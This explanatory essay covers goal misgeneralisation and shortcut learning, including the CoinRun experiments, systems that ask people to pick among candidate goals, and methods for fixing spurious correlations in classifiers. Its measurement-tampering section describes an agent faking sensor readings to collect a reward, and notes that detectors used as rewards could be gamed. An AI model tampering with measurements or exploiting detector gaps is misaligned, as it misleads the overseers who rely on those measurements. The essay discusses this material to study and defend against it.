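1. The agent trained on levels with the coin at the right end, which supplied examples of situations with and without a reward. Each example contained the last two images, to show movement, and a bar whose shade of grey stood for the agent's action.
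2. The agent explored 50 levels with randomly placed coins, moving mainly to the right, and saved the first 50 time steps of each. It received no rewards there.
3. The company's algorithm, ACE, compared these images with the earlier examples and produced two reward functions. One rewarded reaching the right end and the other rewarded getting the coin.
4. The system could then show a person two images, one that scored highly under each function. Choosing the image that showed the intended goal would give the system one bit of information.
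5. The agent trained for another 100,000 time steps on levels with randomly placed coins, using the chosen function as its reward.

A more cautious version maximised the average of the two functions without asking the question. The comparison also included a standard agent, trained only on the usual levels, and a baseline that cycled randomly through three rightward moves. Each played 50,000 new levels.

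| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin | Gain over the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 55.50% | – |
| Standard agent | 59.13% | 3.63 points |
| Agent that pursues both goals | 65.42% | 9.92 points |
| Agent that asks | 71.70% | 16.20 points |

The baseline is high because a coin often lies on the way to the right. The standard agent's small gain may come only from avoiding monsters and lava. In one level, the standard agent jumped against the right wall indefinitely with the coin behind it, while the agent that asked turned back and collected the coin.

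The success rate rose by 12.57 points, and the agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels. Armstrong and colleagues describe this as a more than four-fold improvement, which is a ratio of gains over the baseline rather than of success rates. They didn't train an agent with the true reward on the new levels, so it's hard to tell whether the misses came from a faulty reward function or a lack of skill.

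Unlike the standard agent, the agent that asked also had extra training on the new kind of level. That training was only 0.05% as long as the standard agent's 200 million time steps, so it probably added little general skill. A standard agent with the same extra practice at going right would have shown whether the extra training mattered. The paper also gives only one figure for each agent, without the variation between training runs. It describes which image a person would choose instead of testing people.

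The result is hard to check, mainly because the company did not disclose how ACE worked. The paper calls ACE "proprietary" and gives neither the loss it minimised nor the network it trained. Daniels and colleagues, including Armstrong, published a version of ACE in 2025 but did not repeat the CoinRun experiment, so outsiders don't know whether the published loss would find the same two rewards.

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), an independent group, studied a different kind of question in the same game. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, they let agents ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Asking consistently improved performance, but methods that used the agent's internal state to decide when to ask did not ask until the agent had made mistakes. Further investigation suggested that the internal state did not represent the coin at all.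 If so, adding a second head to such an agent could not recover "get the coin" as a candidate. Somebody would have to retrain the earlier layers or learn the reward separately from the images.

Programmers can sometimes remove the ambiguity by changing the training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents learned to find coins anywhere after training with coins spread over the last 20% of each level. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a training method that doesn't require programmers to know the wrong goal in advance, though it needs levels where the intended and wrong goals lead to different behavior, and a reliable reward in those levels. Asking the programmers is most useful when they can't supply that reward.

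### Acting without an answer

If nobody answers, an agent can try to satisfy all its candidate goals by maximizing their average reward. This works in CoinRun because the goals are compatible. Reaching both the coin and the right end earns an average of 1, and reaching only one earns ½. When goals compete for resources, however, the highest average may come from abandoning one of them.

Armstrong suggests adding the logarithms of the rewards instead:

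ln R₁ + ln R₂

In one of his examples, a system trains on videos of happy people. R₁ rewards making people happy, and R₂ rewards making videos of happy people. The table gives invented scores for four plans. The last column shows people's freedom, which matters to the programmers but isn't among the candidates.

| Plan | R₁: happy people | R₂: videos | Average | ln R₁ + ln R₂ | Freedom (omitted) |
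|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make only videos | 0 | 120 | 60 | −∞ | 40 |
| Make mostly videos | 10 | 100 | 55 | 6.91 | 40 |
| Help people and film them | 40 | 40 | 40 | 7.38 | 40 |
| Confine people in a pleasant studio and film them | 50 | 50 | 50 | 7.82 | 0 |

The average favours making only videos and no happy people. The sum of logarithms rules this out, because ln R falls without limit as R approaches zero. The sum also has diminishing returns: raising a reward from 1 to 2 adds 0.69, while raising it from 100 to 101 adds 0.01. An agent that maximises the sum therefore tends to improve whichever reward is low.

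Another advantage of summing logarithms is that the units don't matter. If the programmers counted seconds of video instead of minutes, R₂ would be 60 times as large and would dominate the average. But the sum of logarithms would rise by ln 60 for every plan, so the order of the plans wouldn't change.

This caution diverts resources from the intended goal. Suppose each reward is proportional to the resources spent on it. With two candidates, the sum is highest when each gets half the resources, so the agent spends half of them on an unintended goal. With a hundred candidates, the intended goal gets 1%. Programmers could give unlikely candidates less weight, but they would need to estimate how likely each one is.

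The sum also doesn't protect a goal that isn't on the list. In the table, the studio scores highest, even though people there have no freedom. If freedom were a third candidate, R₃, the studio would score −∞, and the best plan would be to help people and film them, with a score of 11.07. Armstrong says that having the right extrapolation as a candidate is one of the bigger challenges, and that most of the problem is solved once the system is uncertain whether to aim for happy people or videos of them. The system therefore can't skip the first step of the remedy by acting cautiously.

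Directly opposed goals cause a different problem. If R₂ = −R₁, no plan makes both rewards positive, so the sum of their logarithms isn't defined. Armstrong told AXRP that a conservative combination is "more a placeholder than a full method" and does not really work in such cases. Human flourishing is easy to combine with a goal of making paperclips, but not with a goal of causing suffering.

The interviewer, Daniel Filan, pointed out that opposed candidates are easy to invent. His past behaviour fits a wish for a high bank balance, but it also fits a wish for a high balance until the Bitcoin blockchain reaches a certain length and a low one afterwards. Armstrong replied that a system should ignore sudden reversals unless the person's behaviour gives some evidence of them, and that many strange candidates would cancel out, since for each one that reverses a value, another doubles it. Filan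 asked why the ordinary candidate and its reverse wouldn't also cancel out, leaving the system indifferent. Armstrong then appealed to simplicity, to the absence of such reversals in other human values, and to what people say about how their values should change. So the system needs some knowledge of human values before it can decide which candidates to combine.

### Detecting faked measurements

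Programmers often reward an agent according to measurements, and an agent can sometimes earn the reward by faking them. Suppose several sensors check whether a diamond is still in its vault. An agent could let a thief take the diamond and make the sensors show that it is still there. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) provides datasets for testing methods of detecting this.

The detector first sees trusted examples, in which all the measurements are accurate. On these, "the outcome is good" and "all the measurements are good" are completely correlated. The two come apart in untrusted examples, where an agent may have tampered:

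| Case | Good outcome? | Good measurements? | Among the untrusted examples? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real success | yes | yes | yes |
| Visible failure | no | no | yes |
| Tampering | no | yes | yes |
| Hidden success | yes | no | no |

The agent never tampers when the outcome is good, so hidden success doesn't occur. Whenever the two concepts disagree, the outcome is bad and the measurements are good. Daniels and colleagues therefore trained ACE on only this kind of disagreement, with one head outputting "no" and the other "yes". The head that outputs "no" is the one meant to detect good outcomes, so nobody has to choose between the heads.

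In effect, the programmers answer the question before training, by stating which kind of disagreement can occur. The same shortcut would work for tank photographs if the field contained bright, empty woods but never dim tanks. The answer relies on that assumption being true. A broken sensor that failed to report a diamond would create a hidden success, which the detector was not trained to handle.

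Daniels and colleagues tested the method on two datasets, "Diamond in a Vault" and "Generated Stories", using language models with 350 million and 1 billion parameters. They measured AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random real success above a random fake one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Probing for evidence of tampering did best on both datasets, scoring 0.985 on the diamonds and 0.961 on the stories. ACE came within 1% of probing on the diamonds. On the stories, it did worse than probing but substantially better than the simple baselines. DivDis also beat the baselines but did worse than ACE.

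Probing for evidence of tampering trains a small classifier on the language model's internal state to distinguish trusted examples from untrusted ones in which the measurements contradict each other. Such contradictions suggest that an agent fooled some sensors but not others. ACE ignored the individual measurements in the untrusted data, so Daniels and colleagues suggest that methods like ACE may be useful against an agent skilled enough to leave no failed attempts at tampering. They did not test this.

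The test also suited ACE because about 10% of the untrusted examples were fake successes, which matched ACE's bound of 0.1. But it was harder than the image benchmarks in another way, because all the untrusted examples came from a more difficult setting, which alone might have made the heads disagree.

Both detectors judged a fixed set of examples. If programmers used a detector as a reward, training would favour whatever earned a high score, including outcomes that the detector wrongly accepted. We can't infer from a high AUROC on existing examples how accurate the detector would remain during that training. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* notes that datasets closer to real tampering have yet to be built.

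### Newer systems that ask about goals

Recent work on robots and language models uses parts of the remedy. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) consider a robot that learns from demonstrations. A person carries a cup across a table several times, always keeping it upright but passing a laptop at various distances. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was too busy with the cup to think about it.

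They model the probability of a demonstration τ as

P(τ) ∝ exp( Σᵢ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ) )

Here φᵢ is a feature such as distance from the laptop, θᵢ is how much the person values it, and βᵢ is how much the person attended to it. If βᵢ is zero, θᵢ has no effect on the demonstrations, so the robot can't learn θᵢ from them.

The robot measures how much each feature varies between demonstrations and compares this with the variation in simulated demonstrations where the feature did or didn't matter. It then names the features the person probably neglected, for example by saying that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop, and requests new demonstrations. In simulation and in a study with people and a real robot arm, these targeted requests recovered the reward significantly better than random requests or no requests.

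This method starts from a given list of candidate features, so it doesn't have to discover them. It would probably also miss the ambiguity in CoinRun. A good player reaches both the coin and the right end of the level every time, so neither feature varies and both appear well specified.

Other systems keep several reward models. These usually learn from comparisons, in which a person chooses the better of two outputs. Suppose ten models each estimate the chance that a person will prefer output A. If all ten estimates are 50%, the models agree that people are equally likely to choose either output. If five estimates are 90% and five are 10%, the average is still 50%, but the models disagree about what people value, and a person's answer would favor one group over the other. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses the spread across ten models to choose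 its questions. In its synthetic experiments, a known reward function supplied the answers instead of people.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses the spread between heads to decide which comparisons to collect for training language models. Comparisons determine only the difference between two rewards, so all of a head's scores could rise by 100 without changing its predictions. The training loss therefore keeps each head's average near zero, and another term stops the heads from becoming identical. The spread shows where the model is uncertain, but a head may not represent a goal that a person could name.

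*Test-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting* (2024) is closer to choosing among candidates. Its method trains a varied set of heads on data pooled from many people, then uses a few labels from a new user to give more weight to the heads that fit. Users who want different things can get different weights without retraining. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) tests whether language models can infer goals that a person left out of a robot's instructions. In one version, the model can ask questions, which another language model answers.

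### Would a more capable system need this?

Armstrong told AXRP that some version of concept extrapolation will always be the core of the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. A system's increasing capability can itself separate features that used to go together, so its goals have to change along with its model of the world. He doesn't expect a method for classifying images to work unchanged on a powerful system, but he sees experiments with such methods as a way to develop the theory. He also calls asking people which feature to use a "stopgap" for current systems.

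The essay *Requirements for a STEM-capable AGI Value Learner* argues that a very capable system would handle such ambiguities itself, because any system able to do scientific research must keep several hypotheses in mind, find safe experiments to decide between them, and recognise where its models stop being reliable. In a CoinRun level with the coin in the middle, it would notice that two goals fit its past rewards and try to find out which was right. A system that couldn't do this would be bad at science, and so less dangerous.

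The argument covers only value learners, systems that already try to find out what people prefer and act on it. The essay's author writes "I confidently predict Doom" about a system with a fixed goal written by people. The author also knows of no way to do all the necessary reasoning with a neural network trained by current methods alone.

Even a value learner can't resolve every ambiguity by experiment. In Armstrong and colleagues' new levels, the agent received no rewards, so it couldn't have learned from collecting the coin whether the programmers wanted it, and needed evidence from people instead. A scientifically capable system might choose better questions, but people would still have to answer them.

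A system may also know which goal people intended and pursue another. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares writes that figuring out how to aim a very capable system at anything seems harder to him than figuring out where to aim it. A programmer who chooses the picture of the coin identifies the intended goal, but that choice alone doesn't make the system pursue it. In CoinRun, the system learned to pursue the coin through another 100,000 steps of training, in levels where going right and getting the coin earned different rewards.

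Training on levels with randomly placed coins can leave new ambiguities. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) shows in a formal model that training in an environment that is ambiguous between goals may lead to goal misgeneralisation. These levels separate "get the coin" from "go to the right", but they wouldn't separate "get the coin" from "touch the round yellow object" if every round yellow object in them were a coin. Programmers would have to look for candidate goals again, and if a wrong action could do irreversible harm, they would have to find them before the agent met a situation in which those goals led to different actions.

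## When do simpler fixes work as well or better?

Training several heads and asking programmers about them takes more work than most other ways of dealing with a shortcut. The simpler fixes each depend on something the programmers must know or have beforehand:

| Fix | What the programmers need |
|---|---|
| Collect counterexamples | a guess at the shortcut, or enough labelled target examples to include some exceptions |
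| Balance or reweight groups | some exceptions, and a record of the shortcut's value for every source example |
| Retrain on the classifier's own mistakes | some exceptions, and usually group labels on a smaller set for tuning |
| Retrain the last layer | a held-out set with exceptions, labelled for both the class and the shortcut |
| Crop or mask the shortcut | the shortcut, and a way to remove it without damaging the intended feature |
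| Use a large pretrained model | words for the intended feature that the model understands |

Sometimes no fix is necessary. Lee and colleagues made a version of CelebA in which wavy hair, the intended feature, was completely correlated with high cheekbones, the shortcut. Ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 71.9%, compared with 67.1% for DivDis. Wavy hair is probably easier for a network to detect than high cheekbones, so simplicity bias would have favoured the intended feature.

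It therefore makes sense to test an ordinary classifier on random target examples first. If it labels 59 of them without a mistake, the programmers can be 95% confident that its error rate on the target data is below 5%.

### Collecting exceptions and giving them more weight

A few counterexamples can help a lot. In *Annotation-Free Group Robustness via Loss-Based Resampling*, Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2023) made six versions of Waterbirds, in which the background matched the type of bird in 70% to 100% of the training photographs. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent for ordinary training and for two ways of retraining the last layer.

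| Background matches bird | Ordinary training | Last layer retrained, groups labelled | Last layer retrained, groups guessed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 84.4 | 91.6 | 79.7 |
| 80% | 83.4 | 87.3 | 83.8 |
| 90% | 76.4 | 88.4 | 86.5 |
| 95% | 71.3 | 88.8 | 86.9 |
| 99% | 48.7 | 83.8 | 85.3 |
| 100% | 30.3 | 83.3 | 86.3 |

Ordinary training gained 18 points when 1% of the photographs were exceptions to the correlation, and another 23 when 5% were. In a set of 4,000 photographs, that means 40 and 200 exceptions. Similarly, when Lee and colleagues used pictures of digits joined to vehicles, ordinary training caught up with DivDis as they mixed in more source pictures whose digit didn't predict the vehicle.

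Programmers who suspect that a classifier relies on brightness can photograph tanks on a cloudy day. They can also remove some shortcuts they don't suspect by changing how they collect the data. If Dietterich's laboratory had photographed several classes of insect each day, the bubbles would not have identified the class, even if nobody had noticed them.

Exceptions help more if training gives them extra weight. The standard Waterbirds training set has 4,795 photographs in four groups, of 3,498, 1,057, 184 and 56. The two small groups are the exceptions. A classifier that detects only the background gets 240 photographs wrong, an error rate of 5%. If each group counts equally, its error rate is 50%, so training has a strong reason to look for something better. The reweighted loss is

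¼ Σ_g (1/n_g) Σₓ loss(x)

where n_g is the number of photographs in group g and x runs over those photographs. Each photograph in the smallest group then counts about 62 times as much as one in the largest. Group DRO goes further and minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst.

Both methods require someone to record the background of every training photograph. *Just Train Twice* (2021) therefore treats Group DRO's performance as an upper bound on what to expect from methods without such records. Its own method, JTT, gives more weight to the examples that an ordinary classifier gets wrong. This works when most of those examples are ones where the shortcut fails.

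Training with incomplete group labels can give lower accuracy than training with none. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) reports an accuracy of 60% on the exceptions in Waterbirds with ordinary training and 83% with Group DRO. Group DRO's accuracy fell to about 44% when only some photographs had group labels. A variant designed for missing labels reached about 65%.

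These scores are useful for comparing fixes within one experiment, but they are a poor guide to how well classifiers do today. Even for ordinary training on the standard dataset, worst-group accuracy differs between papers, with 60% here, 63.2% in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (2023) and 71.3% in Ghaznavi and colleagues' experiment. The networks were also small by current standards.

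When the correlation is complete, there is nothing to reweight. Lee and colleagues ran the older methods on such data anyway, with these worst-group accuracies in per cent:

| Method | Waterbirds-CC | MultiNLI-CC |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50.0 | 33.3 |
| Ordinary training | 7.0 | 22.8 |
| JTT | 26.5 | 40.5 |
| Group DRO | 47.1 | 39.8 |
| DivDis | 82.4 | 71.5 |

Group DRO's 47.1% on the birds is well above 7.0% but slightly below the 50% expected from random guessing. Lee and colleagues included these methods only as a naive point of comparison, since they were not designed for complete correlation.

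### Retraining the last layer

A network that relies on brightness may still have features for tanks in its earlier layers. Polina Kirichenko and colleagues used this observation in deep feature reweighting (DFR), which trains a network in the ordinary way, freezes all but the last layer, and fits a new last layer to a small set of examples in which the shortcut no longer predicts the class. Retraining only one layer is fast, but LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) point out in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* that engineers need held-out labels for both the class and the group to build the small set.

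Ghaznavi and colleagues proposed a way to guess the groups:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on about 80% of the data, and run it on the rest.
2. In each class, treat the examples it gets right as ordinary cases and those it gets wrong as exceptions.
3. Keep the clearest cases of each kind, which are the correct answers with the lowest loss and the wrong answers with the highest. (One passage in the paper states this the other way round, but its abstract and diagrams agree on this version.)
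4. Take equal numbers of both and retrain the last layer on them.

The last column of the earlier table shows the results. The method did worse than ordinary training when the correlation was only 70%, probably because many of the classifier's mistakes then had nothing to do with the background. At 90% and above it did much better than ordinary training, and at 99% and 100% it even beat DFR with the true groups. The method still relied on some group labels, however, because Ghaznavi and colleagues used worst-group accuracy on validation data to choose how many examples to keep.

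Retraining the last layer does not solve the problem of complete correlation, despite the result in the bottom row, because only the first stage of training used fully correlated data. The method needs some exceptions, so for the versions at 99% and 100%, the set for retraining the last layer had a correlation of 95%. If the data came from the usual 4,795 photographs, that set would hold about 960 of them, including about 48 exceptions.

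Changing only the last layer raised worst-group accuracy from 30.3% to 83.3%, so the network must already have had usable features for birds, even though the background had matched the bird in every photograph it trained on. Ghaznavi and colleagues started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, and the pretraining probably supplied many of those features. A tank detector might likewise have usable features for tanks, in which case the programmers would need only enough exceptions to fit a new last layer.

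### Comparing methods at the same number of labels

A programmer who labels 16 target photographs to choose a head could instead use those labels to retrain a classifier. A fair comparison therefore gives every method the same number of target labels, including any used for tuning. Lee and colleagues note that earlier methods used labelled target data for tuning, so choosing a head needs no new kind of information.

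DivDis with 4 labels did better on Waterbirds-CC and a version of CelebA than DFR with 128 labels or ordinary training with 128 added exceptions. Lee and colleagues tested several numbers of labels from 4 to 128, but they plotted the accuracies as curves instead of listing them.

The results for ordinary training are about what one would expect. Waterbirds-CC has 4,555 source photographs, so 128 exceptions would make up less than 3% of the enlarged set. In Ghaznavi and colleagues' experiment, ordinary training scored 48.7% when exceptions made up 1% of the data and 71.3% when they made up 5%, both well below DivDis's 82.4%. Giving the 128 exceptions extra weight would probably have made ordinary training more competitive.

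Last-layer retraining has a different problem. A standard image network's last layer has 2,048 weights per class, and many settings of those weights fit 128 examples perfectly. By contrast, choosing between two last layers that are already trained takes only one bit of information.

With more labels, though, DFR does about as well as DivDis. It scored 83.3% in Ghaznavi and colleagues' experiment, compared with 82.4% for DivDis, although the two experiments differed in other ways. DFR had perhaps 960 labelled photographs for retraining, with their backgrounds recorded, while DivDis usually has 16. So DivDis seems to need fewer labels, but not to reach a higher accuracy than DFR can with enough of them. Additional labels can also keep improving a retrained layer, but they don't improve a head that programmers have already chosen unless they train it further.

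How many labels DivDis saves depends on the mix rate. Suppose retraining takes about 50 exceptions, and the programmers don't know the shortcut, so they have to label target examples at random. At a mix rate of 50%, as in Waterbirds, they need about 100 labels, which many teams would simply collect. At 10% they need about 500, and at 1% about 5,000. Asking about disagreements could save thousands of labels at 1%, but the heads are also hardest to train at low mix rates, and ACE has no published results below 10%.

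Aligned AI made a similar argument about efficiency in *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization*. When a system asks a person to label an unfamiliar image, the answer normally determines only that image's label. Asking about an image that distinguishes two candidate goals also reveals which one the person had in mind, so the company considers it a better use of the person's time. Lee and colleagues' comparison supports this argument for two datasets that each have one known shortcut.

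The X-ray experiment gives a rough idea of how much DivDis may have gained from its unlabelled target images in that comparison. Lee and colleagues also tested pseudo-labelling, which trains a classifier on its own predictions for the unlabelled images. Among patients without a drain, pseudo-labelling had an AUROC of 72.1%, compared with 71.7% for ordinary training and 73.7% for DivDis. So unlabelled images alone produced only about a fifth of DivDis's small gain.

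### Using what engineers already know

If programmers know the shortcut, they may be able to remove it from the input. In HappyFaces, where each picture shows a face with "HAPPY" or "SAD" written on it, they could crop out the word. For the tank photographs, they could rescale every picture to the same average brightness.

However, removing a shortcut can leave traces of it. Rescaling the brightness would leave the shadows that the network used in the Dreyfus brothers' version of the story. A fix can also remove too much. A program that masked everything except large metal objects might hide the visible gun barrel of a half-hidden tank.

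Another option, from *Label Efficient Group Robustness via Out of Distribution Concept Curation* (2024), is to correct a biased classifier with sets of example images that represent a known shortcut, such as pictures of land and water backgrounds from a search engine or an image generator. The examples don't have to come from the source or target data, so the method could help programmers who know the shortcut but can't photograph the exceptions.

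Programmers may not need heads even when they don't know the shortcut. Koen Holtman, the commenter who proposed sorting the HappyFaces pictures into four clusters, thought the benchmark was more about clustering than unfamiliar data. In his "general but naive" method, the labelled pictures identify cluster A (smiling faces with "HAPPY") and cluster B (unsmiling faces with "SAD"), which leaves C and D. One classifier then labels A and C "happy", and another labels A and D "happy", so one classifies by expression and the other by word. Holtman didn't expect this method to win the contest, because the initial clustering doesn't use what the labelled pictures show about A and B. A clustering program that used those labels would do better.

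The same method works on the simplified tank photographs, where cluster A is the bright tanks, B is the dim, empty woods, C is the dim tanks, and D is the bright, empty fields. A programmer could label one photograph from C and one from D instead of building the two classifiers. Those two labels would also show whether the intended rule was "tank and bright" or "tank or bright", which a choice between two heads can't show.

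Clustering works only if the program finds the right four clusters. Real photographs might group more naturally by season or camera. If only ten photographs in a thousand break the correlation, a program told to find four clusters may well split the large groups instead of finding the small ones. Holtman added that poor clustering results might be a sign that two classifiers were not enough to cover every way the features could separate. ACE has a similar weakness because it also relies on gaps between concepts, though it uses the source labels to guide the search.

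Some evidence suggests that clustering works on photographs. *Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness* (2022) sorted training images into groups automatically and trained on them as Group DRO does. On Waterbirds, this did better than Group DRO with the official group labels. The paper suggests that flaws in those labels may partly explain the result, because some "water" backgrounds mostly show sand and plants, and some "land" backgrounds contain a lot of water. The advantage appeared only on Waterbirds, and the standard version of that dataset includes exceptions to the usual pairing of bird and background.

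Holtman also questioned the rule against cropping. He agreed that using knowledge of the features would be cheating on a benchmark meant to test general abilities. But if he were buying a safety product from a startup, he would prefer one that encoded a lot of knowledge about the problem, because that is normal in safety engineering.

Aligned AI replied that companies should employ engineers who know the domain. It had designed the benchmark as a toy model of automatically detecting and correcting unexpected changes while engineers monitor a model in use. Its method would be added to a model that such engineers had already trained, and would help them when features that used to occur together no longer did. Holtman accepted this as a good framing.

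This makes the remedy a supplement to the simpler fixes. Engineers would balance the groups and remove the shortcuts they knew about, and the system would detect those they had missed. The published tests don't show how well it would detect them, because the researchers knew both features beforehand and the heads trained on a fixed set of target images. A monitoring system would also have to detect when a new pair of features had separated, without flagging differences that don't matter.

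### Using a large pretrained model

A programmer could also ask a vision-language model, which answers questions about images, whether a photograph contains a tank. The model wouldn't train on the source photographs, so the correlation between tanks and sunshine in them wouldn't matter. But the model might have learned other shortcuts from its own training data.

Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, tested this by collecting real mistakes:

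1. They gave GPT-4o 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images from existing benchmarks, and it got 11,225 wrong.
2. GPT-4o then judged which mistakes might come from a shortcut and suggested what the shortcut was. This left 1,717 questions, and human reviewers reduced them to 194.
3. For each question, an image generator made ten pictures with the suspected shortcut and ten without it, all with the same correct answer. For instance, the weather might be sunny in both sets, with somebody holding an umbrella in only one of them.
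4. The researchers kept a question if at least one of three models did at least 30 percentage points worse on the pictures with the shortcut.

The result was 124 questions, each with a different shortcut. Yang and colleagues tested 15 models on the original images, the generated pictures with the shortcut, and 1,240 ordinary questions from the same benchmarks. The table shows accuracy in per cent for some of the models.

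| Model | Original images | Generated pictures with the shortcut | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.3 | 47.0 | 82.7 |
| o3 | 29.0 | 50.0 | 85.5 |
| o4-mini | 33.1 | 51.5 | 82.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 27.4 | 37.4 | 78.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 11 billion parameters | 37.9 | 42.6 | 73.1 |
| Llama 3.2, 90 billion parameters | 31.5 | 38.1 | 78.2 |
| Guessing | 40.7 | 40.7 | 40.7 |

All 15 models did worse than guessing on the original images, but the researchers chose those images from questions that GPT-4o had got wrong, which makes the result less alarming. The 124 questions also came from almost 56,000, so they show that such mistakes happen but don't show that they are common. The generated pictures are a somewhat fairer test of models that weren't used to choose the questions, and even o3 got half of these pictures wrong.

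Larger models weren't reliably better. The larger Llama model did better than the smaller one on ordinary questions but worse on both sets with shortcuts. On the generated pictures, though, GPT-4o scored twice as high as the smaller GPT-4o mini (47.0% against 23.4%). *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* similarly found that a higher ImageNet score was a poor guide to choosing a network for DivDis or D-BAT.

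All these models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and their developers have since released much more capable ones, so the scores can't show how often current models take shortcuts.

### Telling a model to ignore the shortcut

Yang and colleagues also tried two kinds of prompt on three of the models. In one, they asked the model to reason step by step. In the other, they warned it that the image might contain misleading features, and asked it to describe those features and then answer without relying on them.

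| Model and prompt | Original images | Generated pictures with the shortcut | Ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, plain question | 16.1 | 42.9 | 80.5 |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 25.0 | 48.4 | 77.7 |
| GPT-4o, warning | 41.9 | 58.1 | 78.6 |
| Llama 3.2 11B, plain question | 35.5 | 29.8 | 69.6 |
| Llama 3.2 11B, step by step | 33.1 | 38.2 | 70.5 |
| Llama 3.2 11B, warning | 50.0 | 52.5 | 69.4 |
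| Qwen 2.5 7B, plain question | 37.9 | 41.8 | 70.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, step by step | 37.9 | 48.8 | 74.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, warning | 51.6 | 56.9 | 72.2 |

The warning helped all three models and hardly affected their answers to ordinary questions, so there is little harm in trying it. But the models still got more than 40% of the generated pictures wrong, and Yang and colleagues conclude that prompting alone is unlikely to solve the problem. The warning they tested was general, however. A programmer who knows the shortcut could name it, for example by telling the model to ignore umbrellas when judging the weather, but Yang and colleagues didn't test this.

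Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further, had a larger effect. Yang and colleagues trained two models on some of the shortcuts and tested them on others, with these results:

| Training data | Llama, original images | Llama, ordinary questions | Qwen, original images | Qwen, ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6 | 73.4 | 35.2 | 81.2 |
| Original images | 59.2 | 66.5 | 45.6 | 81.4 |
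| Generated pictures with shortcuts | 80.0 | 56.8 | 78.4 | 67.2 |
| Generated pictures and ordinary questions | 71.2 | 64.7 | 64.8 | 74.5 |

Training on generated pictures roughly doubled accuracy on shortcuts the models had not trained on, which suggests that the models learned something general. (Each test used only about 25 original images, so one question changed accuracy by about four points.) But accuracy on ordinary questions fell by 17 points for Llama and 14 for Qwen. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models had relied on shortcuts to get some of these questions right.

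Another possible explanation is that the fine-tuning data had a shortcut of their own. In every picture with a shortcut, the most obvious cue pointed to a wrong answer, so a model could fit the training labels either by looking at the whole scene or by rejecting the answer that cue suggested. The second rule would also do well on new shortcuts but badly on ordinary questions, where the obvious answer is usually right. It would fit the training labels less well if ordinary questions were mixed in, and mixing them in recovered about half of the lost accuracy.

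### Which fix suits which case?

The table combines three conditions: whether the programmers know the shortcut, whether the correlation is complete, and what target data they can get. "A few answers" means unlabelled target examples and someone willing to label about 4 to 16 of them. "Many labels" means enough to include about 50 exceptions.

| Shortcut known? | Correlation complete? | Target data | Cheapest adequate fix |
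|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | any | balance the groups, or retrain the last layer on a balanced part of the source data |
| yes | yes | none | crop or mask the shortcut, or create counterexamples |
| yes | yes | a few answers | the same, with the answers as a test |
| yes | yes | many labels | retrain the last layer |
| no | no | none | give more weight to the classifier's mistakes, or have a person describe them, as in Clarify |
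| no | no | a few answers | the same, with the answers as a test |
| no | no | many labels | retrain the last layer |
| no | yes | none | ask about named features, heat maps or altered copies of source images |
| no | yes | a few answers | ask which candidate is right, using disagreement examples |
| no | yes | many labels | retrain the last layer |

A large pretrained model could replace the fix in any row if it already recognises the intended feature by name and does well on a labelled sample. A model is more likely to meet both conditions for tanks than for the stages of follicles in rat ovaries.

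Asking about candidate features is the only option in two rows of the table, where the shortcut is unknown, the correlation is complete and labels are scarce. If the target examples form clear clusters, it is simpler to ask for a label for one example from each new cluster. Without target examples, the system can ask only about features that the network already represents or that an image generator can change.

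Programmers who don't know the shortcut usually can't tell whether the correlation is complete either, because source data can't reveal a shortcut that holds for every source example. The random sample of target examples suggested earlier can reveal it if the mix rate isn't too low. At a mix rate of 1%, a sample of 59 has a 55% chance of containing no exceptions, in which case a brightness detector would pass the test.
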